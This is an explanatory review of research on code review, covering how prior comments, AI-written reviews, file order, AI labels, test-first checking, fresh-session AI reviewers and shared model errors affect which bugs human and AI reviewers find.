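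The reported totals are also too low to be realistic. More than half the units reported fewer than five errors in a year, whereas the Sydney observers recorded about 3,100 errors in 5,140 doses. The Sydney study defined errors much more broadly, but the gap suggests that most errors in the Italian units went unnoticed or unreported. Most units had no annual error report, so staff were estimating from memory two or three years later. The survey also did not separate independent checks from primed ones, so its "all drugs" group may consist largely of units where two nurses sign for everything.

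A British research programme may provide better evidence. Bradford Teaching Hospitals' *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (2026) is the protocol for a feasibility study of stopping unnecessary double-checks. Halligan (2025) describes plans for a larger trial to follow, in which groups that switch to single-checking later will serve as the comparison. If those groups check medicines as most wards do now, the trial will compare single checks mainly with primed double-checks, in which the second checker already knows the first checker's result. The value of independent checks on a working ward would then remain unmeasured.

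## Code review: the influence of earlier comments and AI-written reviews

In code review, a programmer's colleagues check a proposed change before it becomes part of a shared program. Review is nearly always visible, and later reviewers usually see an earlier reviewer's comments on particular lines as well as the verdict, so they learn about specific faults. In one experiment, a colleague's comment helped reviewers find a similar bug that most would otherwise have overlooked. In another, reviewers given a full AI-written review focused their comments on the lines it named and did not find more of the serious problems.

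### What a later reviewer sees

The programmer submits a "pull request", which shows the new lines beside the old ones and usually describes what the change is for. Reviewers look for bugs and for code that will be hard to understand or modify later, and attach comments to particular lines. The programmer replies or revises the code, and the reviewers eventually approve or reject the change.

Common review tools show each comment to everyone as soon as someone posts it. A later reviewer can therefore read the description, the earlier comments, the author's replies and any approvals before looking at the code. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) contrast this with scientific peer review, where referees normally judge a paper separately, at least at first.

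Earlier approvals may matter too. According to Spadini and colleagues, Thongtanunam and Hassan studied tens of thousands of changes to two open-source systems and found a link between how often reviewers voted the same way as earlier reviewers and how prone a change was to defects, although other factors mattered more. The link does not show whether reviewers followed the earlier votes or reached the same view themselves.

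Many pull requests now carry AI comments as well. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) describes 16 tools that post them. A team can set a tool to run whenever someone opens a pull request, so its comments may be there before any person has looked at the change. Some tools comment on the relevant lines, as a colleague would, while others post one comment per file or one for the whole change.

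AI review can also replace human review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company that told its engineers to double their output with AI. The share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with a human review fell from 89% to 68%. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. An approval without comment, like a nurse's second signature, doesn't show what the reviewer examined.

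### One comment from a colleague

Spadini and colleagues tested the influence of a single comment on 85 people, most of them working programmers. Each participant reviewed one of two pieces of Java code, each with three bugs, two of one kind and one of another. About half the participants, chosen at random, saw a comment that correctly pointed out one of the two bugs of the same kind. The researchers had written the comment but presented it as an earlier reviewer's.

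The comment on the first piece of code was about a "null pointer" bug, in which the program fails because a value it needs is missing. Reviewers seldom check a function's inputs for missing values because they expect the rest of the program to have done so. The comment on the second piece was about a corner case, a type of bug reviewers routinely look for, in which an unusual input makes the program return a wrong result.

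| Bug the comment did not mention | Found with comment visible | Found without comment |
|---|---|---|
| First code: another null pointer bug | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| First code: wrong-result bug | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Second code: another corner-case bug | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Second code: null pointer bug | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant. The supposed earlier reviewer had reported one null pointer bug and missed the other, so if a participant also missed the second bug, it counted as a joint miss. The visible comment cut these joint misses from 88% to 38%, a benefit that blinding the second reviewer would have removed.

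The researchers had expected the comment to distract participants from the other kind of bug, but found no significant sign that it did. They conclude that existing comments act as reminders and that their data give no reason to hide such comments. However, across both pieces of code, 63% of participants who saw a comment found the other kind of bug, compared with 71% of those who saw none. The groups were small, so this gap could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a real drop of more than 25 percentage points.

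The experiment also tested only a correct comment, so it does not show what happens when an earlier reviewer raises a false alarm or approves a change that contains a bug. Approving a change that contains a bug is the closest equivalent to a first reader's mistaken "normal" in breast screening.

### A full review from an AI

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 participants, all but one of them working developers, completed 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs, such as a stopwatch and a game of tic-tac-toe. The researchers had planted 48 problems in the programs. Some were bugs, such as a hexadecimal converter that used base 8 instead of 16. Most were flaws that make a program harder to maintain, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation.

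The researchers compared three conditions, with 24 reviews in each:

- Reviewers worked without an AI review.
- Reviewers started with a review by GPT-4. They could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own.
- Reviewers started with a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers wrote it themselves and had GPT-4 reword it, but told participants that an AI had produced it. This simulated a future AI that catches every important problem.

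| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues listed at the start (average) | None | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the submitted review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems reported (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review (average) | 42 | 56 | 57 |

Reviewers kept an average of 89% of GPT-4's points. They reported more issues than unaided reviewers, but the additional ones were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, other issues found by unaided reviewers averaged 1.8, and other issues raised by GPT-4 averaged 1.6.

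GPT-4's review did not help reviewers report more of the planted problems, which is odd because it listed 42% of them on average. If an unaided reviewer catches half the problems and GPT-4 independently catches 42%, the two together would miss 29% (0.5 × 0.58) and catch 71%. Reviewers who saw GPT-4's comments reported only about 50%, not many more than GPT-4 had listed.

Tufano and colleagues conclude that the AI review biased reviewers, who found hardly any planted problems beyond those it listed. But GPT-4 and the reviewers may also have tended to spot the same easy problems. If so, even separate reviews would together have caught little more than 50% of the planted problems. The published averages don't show how often unaided reviewers found the problems that GPT-4 missed, which we would need to know to tell these explanations apart.

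The experiment was also too small to rule out a sizeable effect. After adjustment for the program and the reviewer's experience, the odds of reporting a planted problem were almost the same with and without GPT-4's review, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from halving those odds to doubling them.

The lines that people commented on are better evidence that the AI changed their behaviour. Individual reviews covered about as many lines in each condition, but unaided reviewers differed more in which lines they chose. Some of the overlap among reviewers given an AI review arose simply because people reviewing the same program received the same AI comments and kept most of them. Even so, a second human reviewer will probably add less if both people start from the same AI review.

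The complete review did not save time either. Reviewers who received it spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 for those who started without a review, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. They also kept looking for problems, which was sensible because nobody had told them the review listed every planted one, and they added between five and six issues of their own. Because all the planted problems were real, this condition cannot show whether reviewers would have rejected a false comment.

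### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Spadini and colleagues recommend keeping earlier comments visible, while Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the person has finished. Their results differ less than their recommendations, since neither experiment found a significant drop in the bugs that reviewers detected. Tufano and colleagues base their advice largely on where people commented, which Spadini and colleagues did not report.

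The amount of feedback probably explains some of the remaining difference. A reviewer who sees a single comment can tell that most of the code is unexamined, and so still has a reason to search. A review with nine points looks finished, and checking it leaves less time and attention for searching. Reviewers could also apply the idea in the null pointer comment elsewhere in the code, whereas many of GPT-4's comments concerned only the lines they were attached to.

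The source of the comments also differed, and reviewers may have assumed that an AI had read every line or that a colleague had stopped after finding one bug. But the supposed source of a label made almost no difference in Howard and colleagues' face-matching experiment, so the source may matter less here than the amount of feedback.

The instructions also differed. Spadini and colleagues asked participants to report only bugs, while Tufano and colleagues' participants could also report problems with style and documentation, and GPT-4 raised many such issues. A better comparison would use the same code throughout, include some incorrect comments, and vary both the number of comments and whether they were labeled as written by a person or an AI.

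### How the order of files steers attention

File order can shift reviewers' attention even when nobody has expressed an opinion. Popular tools list the changed files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that later files received fewer comments, even after accounting for the number of changed lines and whether the file contained tests.

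Later files might have had fewer faults, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They asked 106 people to review five files, with one bug in the first file and a different bug in the last, and swapped the two for a random half of participants. When a corner-case bug was in the first file, 34 of 56 people found it (61%), compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it was in the last. The other bug was a missing instruction that makes the program charge the wrong shipping cost. It showed a smaller difference that could be due to chance (52% when it was in the first file and 43% when it was in the last).

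Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Yet about three-quarters said a bug's position had not affected whether they found it. The effect may be weaker in everyday work. *Does Order Matter?* (2026), an analysis of 330,343 pull requests, found only modest links between a file's position and bugs found later.

Some of the AI's influence in Tufano and colleagues' experiment may therefore have come from directing reviewers' attention, without reviewers deferring to its judgment. File order can also make two blinded reviewers more likely to miss bugs in the same file. Suppose that both start with the first file and their misses are otherwise independent. At the rates for the corner-case bug, both would miss it 15% of the time if it were in the first file and 41% of the time if it were in the last, an average of 28%. If the second reviewer read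 the files in reverse order, both would miss it 25% of the time in either position, which is slightly below the previous average but well below the previous 41% for the last file.

### What newer studies add

GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model would probably find more of the planted problems. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of AI reviewers, still cites Tufano and colleagues' results in its warning against trusting AI reviews too much. Most newer research describes working projects, where nobody controlled what reviewers saw.

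This research gives little support to the idea that AI reviews save people time. After projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, their maintainers reviewed about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026). In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Those who used AI for reviewing found it no easier to keep up with the volume of changes. They may have turned to AI because they were already overloaded, so the survey cannot show that AI failed to help them.

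Randomised trials at Meta give firmer evidence that the way information is displayed affects reviewers. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a tool that writes a code fix in response to a reviewer's comment. The fixes were meant for the code's author, but reviewers who could see them felt responsible for checking them and spent 5.5% longer looking at each change. When Meta made the fixes less prominent but still available to reviewers, the slowdown was no longer significant. The trials did not measure how many bugs reviewers missed.

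*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined the speed and quality of reviews in 1.02 million pull requests from 207 projects. In many projects, reviews that an AI agent started led to faster decisions than human-only reviews, but not to better quality. The study judged quality by warning signs, such as very large changes or heavy reliance on one reviewer, and did not count missed bugs. It measured speed in days per thousand lines of code, which could make AI agents look faster than they were because they tended to review larger changes.

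People in working software projects seem less willing to accept AI suggestions than Tufano and colleagues' participants were. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people. The 89% in the experiment is only loosely comparable, because keeping a comment in a review takes less effort than changing a program. At the company studied in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), programmers marked 73.8% of the AI's comments as addressed. Human reviewers there wrote about as many comments per pull request as before, which suggests they had not simply left the search for problems to the AI.

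AI reviewers also continued to raise minor points after GPT-4. In *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, Amro and Alalfi (2025) gave Copilot code with known security holes. Copilot often missed serious ones, such as flaws that let an attacker send commands to a database, and mostly commented on style and spelling. A reviewer who assumed the code was safe because Copilot hadn't flagged these flaws would have made the error of omission expected from automation bias. The test is more than a year old, and later versions may do better.

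### An AI review first, or help on request

A team could let reviewers ask the AI for help instead of giving them its full review at the start. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company. Ten employees each reviewed two real pull requests with an assistant based on OpenAI's o4-mini. The assistant began one review with a summary and a list of possible problems, and in the other it answered only when asked. The researchers encouraged specific questions in the second version, which they designed partly in response to Tufano and colleagues' finding that highlighted lines can draw attention away from the rest of the code.

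Most participants preferred to have the AI's review first, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code. Some preferred to ask the AI for help when they knew the code well or wanted to keep control of the review. One worried about being "colored" by the AI's suggestions and missing something else. Another thought the risk was worth taking, because a team that now misses ten issues might miss only two with the tool.

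These are preferences, and the researchers did not count the bugs participants found. They also sat in on the sessions and sometimes helped participants rephrase their questions. Participants understandably preferred an AI review for unfamiliar code, but reviewers who don't know the code are also the least able to notice what the AI has left out. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for controlled experiments that compare unprompted warnings with explanations on request and check whether reviewers verify the AI's output before acting on it.

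Help on request differs from reveal after commitment because a reviewer can ask the AI before forming her own view. She may also never ask, as people in Kokje and colleagues' face-matching experiment usually didn't when they had the choice. The WirelessCar participant who worried about being influenced suggested looking for issues first, then asking the AI whether there are any more.

### What separate reviews could add

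The value of that order depends on how much an AI finds that a person does not. Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026), in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, collected 447 suggestions that human reviewers had made on 179 pull requests, then had GPT-4 Turbo review the same code without seeing those suggestions. The model repeated 45 of them (10%), or 103 (23%) counting vague or partial matches.

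The AI also made 1,189 comments that matched no human comment. The researchers judged a sample of these and found that 43% raised a worthwhile point, 25% were wrong or irrelevant, and the rest were too general to be much use. One AI comment identified a bug that the human reviewers had missed, where a program shortened a list of failed website domains but stored the result in the variable for renewed ones.

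If the sample is typical, the AI raised about 500 useful points that people had not raised, slightly more than the 447 suggestions people made. Separate human and AI reviews could therefore produce about twice as many useful comments as the human review alone, but someone would have to read more than two of the AI's additional comments for each useful one.

The low overlap does not prove that people and AI have different blind spots. Most of the human suggestions concerned the style or structure of working code, and there is almost no limit to the changes of that kind a reviewer might propose. Two people might overlap just as little, but Crupi and colleagues did not test this by having a second person review the same changes. Tufano and colleagues' unaided reviewers also varied widely in which lines they commented on. The overlap could be much higher for serious bugs, which competent reviewers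 should agree on. GPT-4 identified 42% of the problems planted in Tufano and colleagues' small programs.

Missing context does not seem to explain the low overlap either. The AI had seen one file at a time, so the researchers repeated the test, giving it the description, all the changed files, and as much related code as would fit. The share of human suggestions it repeated fell to 4%, and it approved 56% of the changes without comment, although people had found something to improve in every one. A newer model might use the extra context better.

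Both Crupi and colleagues and Tufano and colleagues recommend using the AI as a further check after the human review. This is reveal after commitment, and it may suit code review better than radiology. The veterinary radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study rarely revised their answers, but revising meant admitting a mistake. A code reviewer can add the AI's useful comments to her own without withdrawing anything. The code's author then receives both sets of comments and has more false alarms to sort out, just as patient recalls increase when either reader's flag is enough.

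Newman and colleagues instead suggest that developers deal with the AI's comments before they submit a change, an idea that a WirelessCar participant also raised. The human reviewer would then see corrected code and would not need to read the AI's comments, but would still know that an AI had checked the code. Some of the developers Newman and colleagues interviewed worried less about small defects when they trusted an AI to have removed them. A second reviewer can rely on the first even when the first reviewer's comments are hidden, just as nurses can rely on a colleague who they know will check their work.

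## Reviewing AI-generated code

Code review is harder to blind than a second reading of a mammogram. A second radiologist can examine the image without knowing the first reader's verdict, but the code a reviewer examines is itself the author's answer. A team can still make the review partly blind by withholding the author's explanation and tests, or by having the reviewer work out what the code should do before she opens it.

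The person who asks an AI to write code is often the only one who reviews it. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that 40.1% of AI-written pull requests in a sample of public projects had no reviewer other than the developer who had invoked the AI. The equivalent figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Although that developer did not write the code, she wrote the request, so she may forget to check for anything she forgot to ask for.

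### One wrong formula, three checks

Suppose an insurer needs a function that calculates refunds when customers cancel one-year policies. The specification, which describes what the function must do, says to refund the premium in proportion to the days left, based on the actual number of days in the policy year. An AI writes:

refund = premium × days left / 365

The formula is right for most policies but wrong for any that include 29 February, because those last 366 days.

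Under visible review, the reviewer opens the change and sees a familiar formula. The AI has supplied a passing test, in which a customer who paid £730 cancels with 100 days left and gets back £200. The reviewer could still notice that 365 conflicts with the specification, but she is checking an answer she has been shown instead of working one out herself, like a nurse whose colleague tells her what is in the syringe.

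Alternatively, she could write her own tests from the specification before opening the change. She notices the phrase "actual number of days" and decides to test a leap year, using a 2028 policy with a premium of £732 and 100 days left. The refund should be £732 × 100 / 366, or £200. The function returns £200.55, so the test fails. This is a form of reveal after commitment, because she records her expected answer before she sees the code. The computer makes the comparison, so she cannot overlook the discrepancy unless she changes the test. But if she tests only ordinary years, she will miss the mistake.

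She could also use blinded verification, writing the whole function herself without seeing the AI's version and then running both on thousands of random policies. If her version counts the days between the start and end dates, the two will disagree on about a quarter of the policies, even if she never thought about leap years. Blinded verification takes the most work, and when the versions disagree, she must find out which is wrong. If both versions divide by 365, they will agree on every policy and the comparison will miss the error.

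All three checks depend on the specification. If it said only "in proportion to the time left", dividing by 365 might be acceptable. Separate solutions could still expose the ambiguity, because two people who read the instruction differently would calculate different refunds.

### How people read a proposed solution

Some of the most direct evidence on anchoring to a proposed solution predates AI coding tools. *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions* (Wyrich, Merz and Graziotin, 2022) cites a 2006 study by Allen and Parsons of developers writing database queries. Those who modified existing queries finished faster than those who started from scratch, but their queries were less accurate and they were more overconfident. However, the study did not test code review.

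Wyrich and colleagues tested whether a rating given in advance changes how people judge code. They asked 206 students and 50 professionals to rate how hard a piece of code was to understand, from 1 to 10. Beforehand, they told some participants that an expert system, which did not exist, had rated it 3, told others that it had rated it 8, and gave the rest no rating. For the harder of two pieces of code, students' ratings averaged 4.7 when they were told 3, 5.3 when they were given no rating and 6.2 when they were told 8. The researchers found no sign that professionals were less susceptible, though there were few of them.

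The experiment measured how comprehensible participants rated the code. It couldn't measure whether they missed bugs, because the code contained none. In an earlier experiment with 43 students, displaying a score changed the students' ratings but not how well they understood the code. A hint that code is simple may therefore make reviewers feel more comfortable without making them miss more bugs.

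Research on AI suggestions has a similar gap. Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, watched 14 developers work on their own projects with AI for an hour each. Biases in the category "fixation" led to the most actions that developers later undid, redid or discarded. Such a reversal means that effort was wasted, but also that the developer noticed a problem. The study did not test whether fixation leads people to miss bugs.

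### What an "AI-generated" label changes

Labelling code as AI-generated might make reviewers more suspicious of it or more trusting. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some sections as written by a fictional AI tool. Each section appeared with the label for some participants and without it for others.

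Participants spent longer looking at labelled code. On a complex 25-line section, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, but it made little difference on very short sections. The length of participants' eye movements, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, did not change, but many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly.

The additional time might help, since Khojah and colleagues cite a study in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs. But finding a bug is also a reason to keep looking. Khojah and colleagues had planted faults in the files but did not count how many of them the participants found.

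The label also displayed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants said they used the prompt. Some treated it as a specification and looked back and forth to check the code against it. The extra viewing time may therefore come partly from comparing the code with the prompt, not just from believing that an AI wrote the code.

Other studies suggest that labeling code as AI-generated can change what reviewers look at. According to Khojah and colleagues, Bertram and colleagues found that reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they thought a machine had produced the change. That shift would be unwise if the same AI had written both the code and the tests.

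AI labels may matter less where AI use is routine. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), each participant reviewed four pieces of code. The researchers randomly varied whether the author was a junior or a principal engineer and whether the author had used AI. The author's seniority biased reviewers' ratings, but disclosure of AI use did not.

There is still little evidence on people who review AI-written code. These experiments mainly measured ratings and eye movements, and none compared reading a change with writing tests for it first. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of reviewers, also notes limited evidence on how approval decisions differ between human-written and AI-written changes.

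### When an AI writes the tests

There is better evidence comparing tests written before and after the code when an AI writes both the code and the tests. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models solve programming tasks from three standard collections. They kept only solutions whose faults were relatively hard to detect. Each model then wrote tests, either in the same conversation as the faulty code or in a new one containing only the task description.

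Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with 14% for tests written after the code. Giving the models the description along with the code barely helped, so they seem to have relied mainly on the code. Asking them to reason step by step or verify their own tests did not remove the disadvantage.

Code coverage would not have revealed the problem, because the tests from either method ran more than 95% of the lines on average. Tests written from the description often triggered fewer faults than tests written by models that had seen the code, yet they detected more. This suggests that models that had seen the code often chose an input that triggered a fault but gave the wrong expected result. In the refund example, such a test would use a leap year but expect £200.55.

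Hiding the code therefore helped, but the tests still missed three-quarters of the faults. A model that misinterprets a task when writing the code may misinterpret it again when writing the tests. The study used only faulty solutions, so it does not show how often each kind of test would wrongly reject a correct program.

A person could check the AI's tests instead of its code, but this is also difficult. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 programmers correct functions, each with an AI-written assertion, which is a line of code that states what must be true of the function's result. For example, one function checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given limit. One assertion for this function ignored pairs of equal numbers, so it would reject the right answer for a list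 that contained the same number twice.

The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones. They were about equally confident in both cases. Explanations in plain English did not improve accuracy overall. Programmers were less accurate with poor explanations than with good ones, and more confident with poor explanations than with none. The experiment had no group that worked out the answer before seeing the assertion, so it does not show how much of the failure was due to anchoring.

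People may find concrete examples easier to check than general rules. In a user study described in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), participants could generally tell whether an AI's tests matched what the code was supposed to do. The tasks were simple and tightly controlled, and the researchers warn that the result may not hold for more complex programs.

### A reviewer in a fresh session

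AI can also review the code. If the model that wrote the code reviews it in the same conversation, its earlier reasoning is still in the context and can influence the review. A new session that contains only the code removes that influence and takes little effort to set up.

*Aether.jl* (2026) describes an astrophysics program whose developers found that AI sessions often missed flaws in code they had just written. The developers now have a separate session review each substantial change, often using a model from another company. The reviewing session receives the change, the design document and the project's rules, but not the conversation that produced the code.

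A controlled test gives this practice only limited support. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of work, a third of them code, and planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed the work under different conditions.

| What the reviewing session contained | Errors found | Comments that identified a real error |
|---|---|---|
| Only the finished work | 27% | 32% |
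| The whole production conversation | 28% | 26% |
| The conversation and a first review | 23% | 21% |

The fresh session clearly did better than a second review in the original session on a score that combines both measures, but it was not clearly better than a single review there. The paper's first version had reported a clear advantage over the single review. Song later withdrew that finding after excluding one set of reviews whose records could not be verified and seeing that the advantage did not hold across repeated runs.

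Song planted the errors, so they did not come from the model's own reasoning, and the experiment cannot show whether a reviewer that sees the reasoning behind a genuine mistake is more likely to repeat it. In a study by Tsui that Song cites, models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when they appeared to come from elsewhere.

A fresh session is blinded only if the team leaves out other clues. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* that information about the code's author, the wording of the task and an earlier verdict could all change AI reviewers' judgments of identical code.

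### Mistakes that different models share

A fresh session still uses a model with the same training, so it may make the same mistake even without seeing the first answer. Using another company's model helps less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues analysed two leaderboards, the larger of which covered 349 models. On that leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% expected by chance. After adjusting for accuracy and other factors, they found that agreement was about seven percentage points higher between models from the same company on this leaderboard and about two points higher on the smaller one, so most of the agreement remained when the companies differed.

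Shared errors occur in programming as well as on multiple-choice questions. Ron and colleagues tested AI-written programs and found that they failed together far more often than chance would predict. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which covers twelve models and 224 problems, also reports that correlated failures limit the benefit of a majority vote.

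Zietsman (2026) looked for shared errors in code review. In the first of three small experiments, Claude caught five textbook bugs every time. In the second, the bugs violated industry-specific conventions. One insurance function always divided by 365, a well-known warning sign, and Claude caught it in all five attempts. But Claude never noticed that another function estimated interest rates with a straight line where the bond market uses a logarithmic method. It raised an unrelated concern and called the code correct.

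The third experiment used four AI reviewers, though Amazon Q ran on an older Claude model. None had a specification, and each reviewed every function five times.

| Planted bug | Claude | OpenAI Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel times for jet and piston aircraft swapped | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Wrong boundary for the gas industry's trading day | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
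| Code for an injury's external cause accepted as the main diagnosis | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Wrong digit weights in a check of ship identity numbers | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Error in an electricity bill | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Claude and Codex, from different companies, missed the same two bugs. Each missed 40% of the bugs. If their errors had been independent, the expected joint miss rate would have been 16%, but it was 40%. Adding Gemini would have caught the fuel error, which Claude's reviews had repeatedly defended as the official rule. No combination of the four models would have caught the diagnosis error. Rerunning the same model would also have added little, because the models usually gave the same result in all five runs.

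Tests based on specifications caught all five bugs, but Zietsman had written each test to target a bug he already knew about. Ordinary specifications would not be written with known bugs in mind. With only five planted bugs, the experiment also cannot show how often AI reviewers miss such errors in real projects.

If a specification states that the code for an external cause, such as a fall, can never be the main diagnosis, a test can enforce that rule even if no model knows it. But someone who knows the rule has to write it down. An AI that drafts the specification from its own knowledge could leave out the same rule that an AI reviewer would miss.

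The reviewers had no specification, so the experiment also does not test how well they would have used one. Zietsman found by accident that having one could matter. In the first version of the second experiment, comments in the code stated the industry conventions, so Claude could compare the code with them. In the third experiment, Gemini found and read the specification files on the computer, so Zietsman had to repeat its reviews without access to them. But written requirements do not guarantee a reliable review. Zietsman cites research in which models often misjudged whether code met its requirements and sometimes rejected correct programs.

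### Directing reviewers to selected regions

When there is too much AI-written code to read closely, software can select the parts that most need attention. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes Spotlight, a feature of a system at Meta. One AI pass proposes regions of code that may contain a problem, and another checks each one. Reviewers then see the few most serious, with a reason for each.

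The researchers compared Spotlight with Meta's existing AI reviewer on 298 past changes, including 208 with a problem that a human reviewer had reported. At least one of Spotlight's top five regions matched a real defect in 9.8% of those 208 changes, compared with 3.0% for the older tool. Spotlight's rate was about three times as high, but it pointed to the wrong places or nowhere in the other 90%, so a reviewer who read only the selected regions would miss most of the known problems.

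Some of Spotlight's gain may also come from flagging more changes. It flagged 58% of the changes with known problems, compared with 24% for the older tool. The published averages imply that it also flagged about 38% of the changes with no known problem, compared with about 5% for the older tool. Because the known problems came from human reviewers' comments, the test could not measure whether Spotlight finds bugs that people overlook.

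Maddila and colleagues did not measure whether Spotlight helps people find more bugs. Their clearest result from live use concerns another feature, which estimates how far the code has drifted from what the developer wanted. It uses a form of blinding in which the AI infers the developer's intention from the conversation and other records without seeing the code, and separately summarises the code without seeing the conversation. The AI then compares the two and scores the drift from 0 to 100. For the refund function, the comparison might show that the developer asked for the actual number of days but the code used 365.

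Authors who saw the score reduced the drift in their next version by 5.8 points more than authors who did not. However, those who saw it had chosen to use the new interface, so they may have been more careful to begin with. An AI calculated the scores, and a lower score does not necessarily mean fewer bugs.

Meta lets some authors approve their own changes without waiting for a second person when the system rates the risk as low. Nobody has attributed a defect to these changes, but engineers later reverted 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of standard changes. The researchers did not assign changes to the two routes at random, and engineers can revert a change for reasons other than a bug, so the difference does not measure how many errors a second reviewer would have caught.
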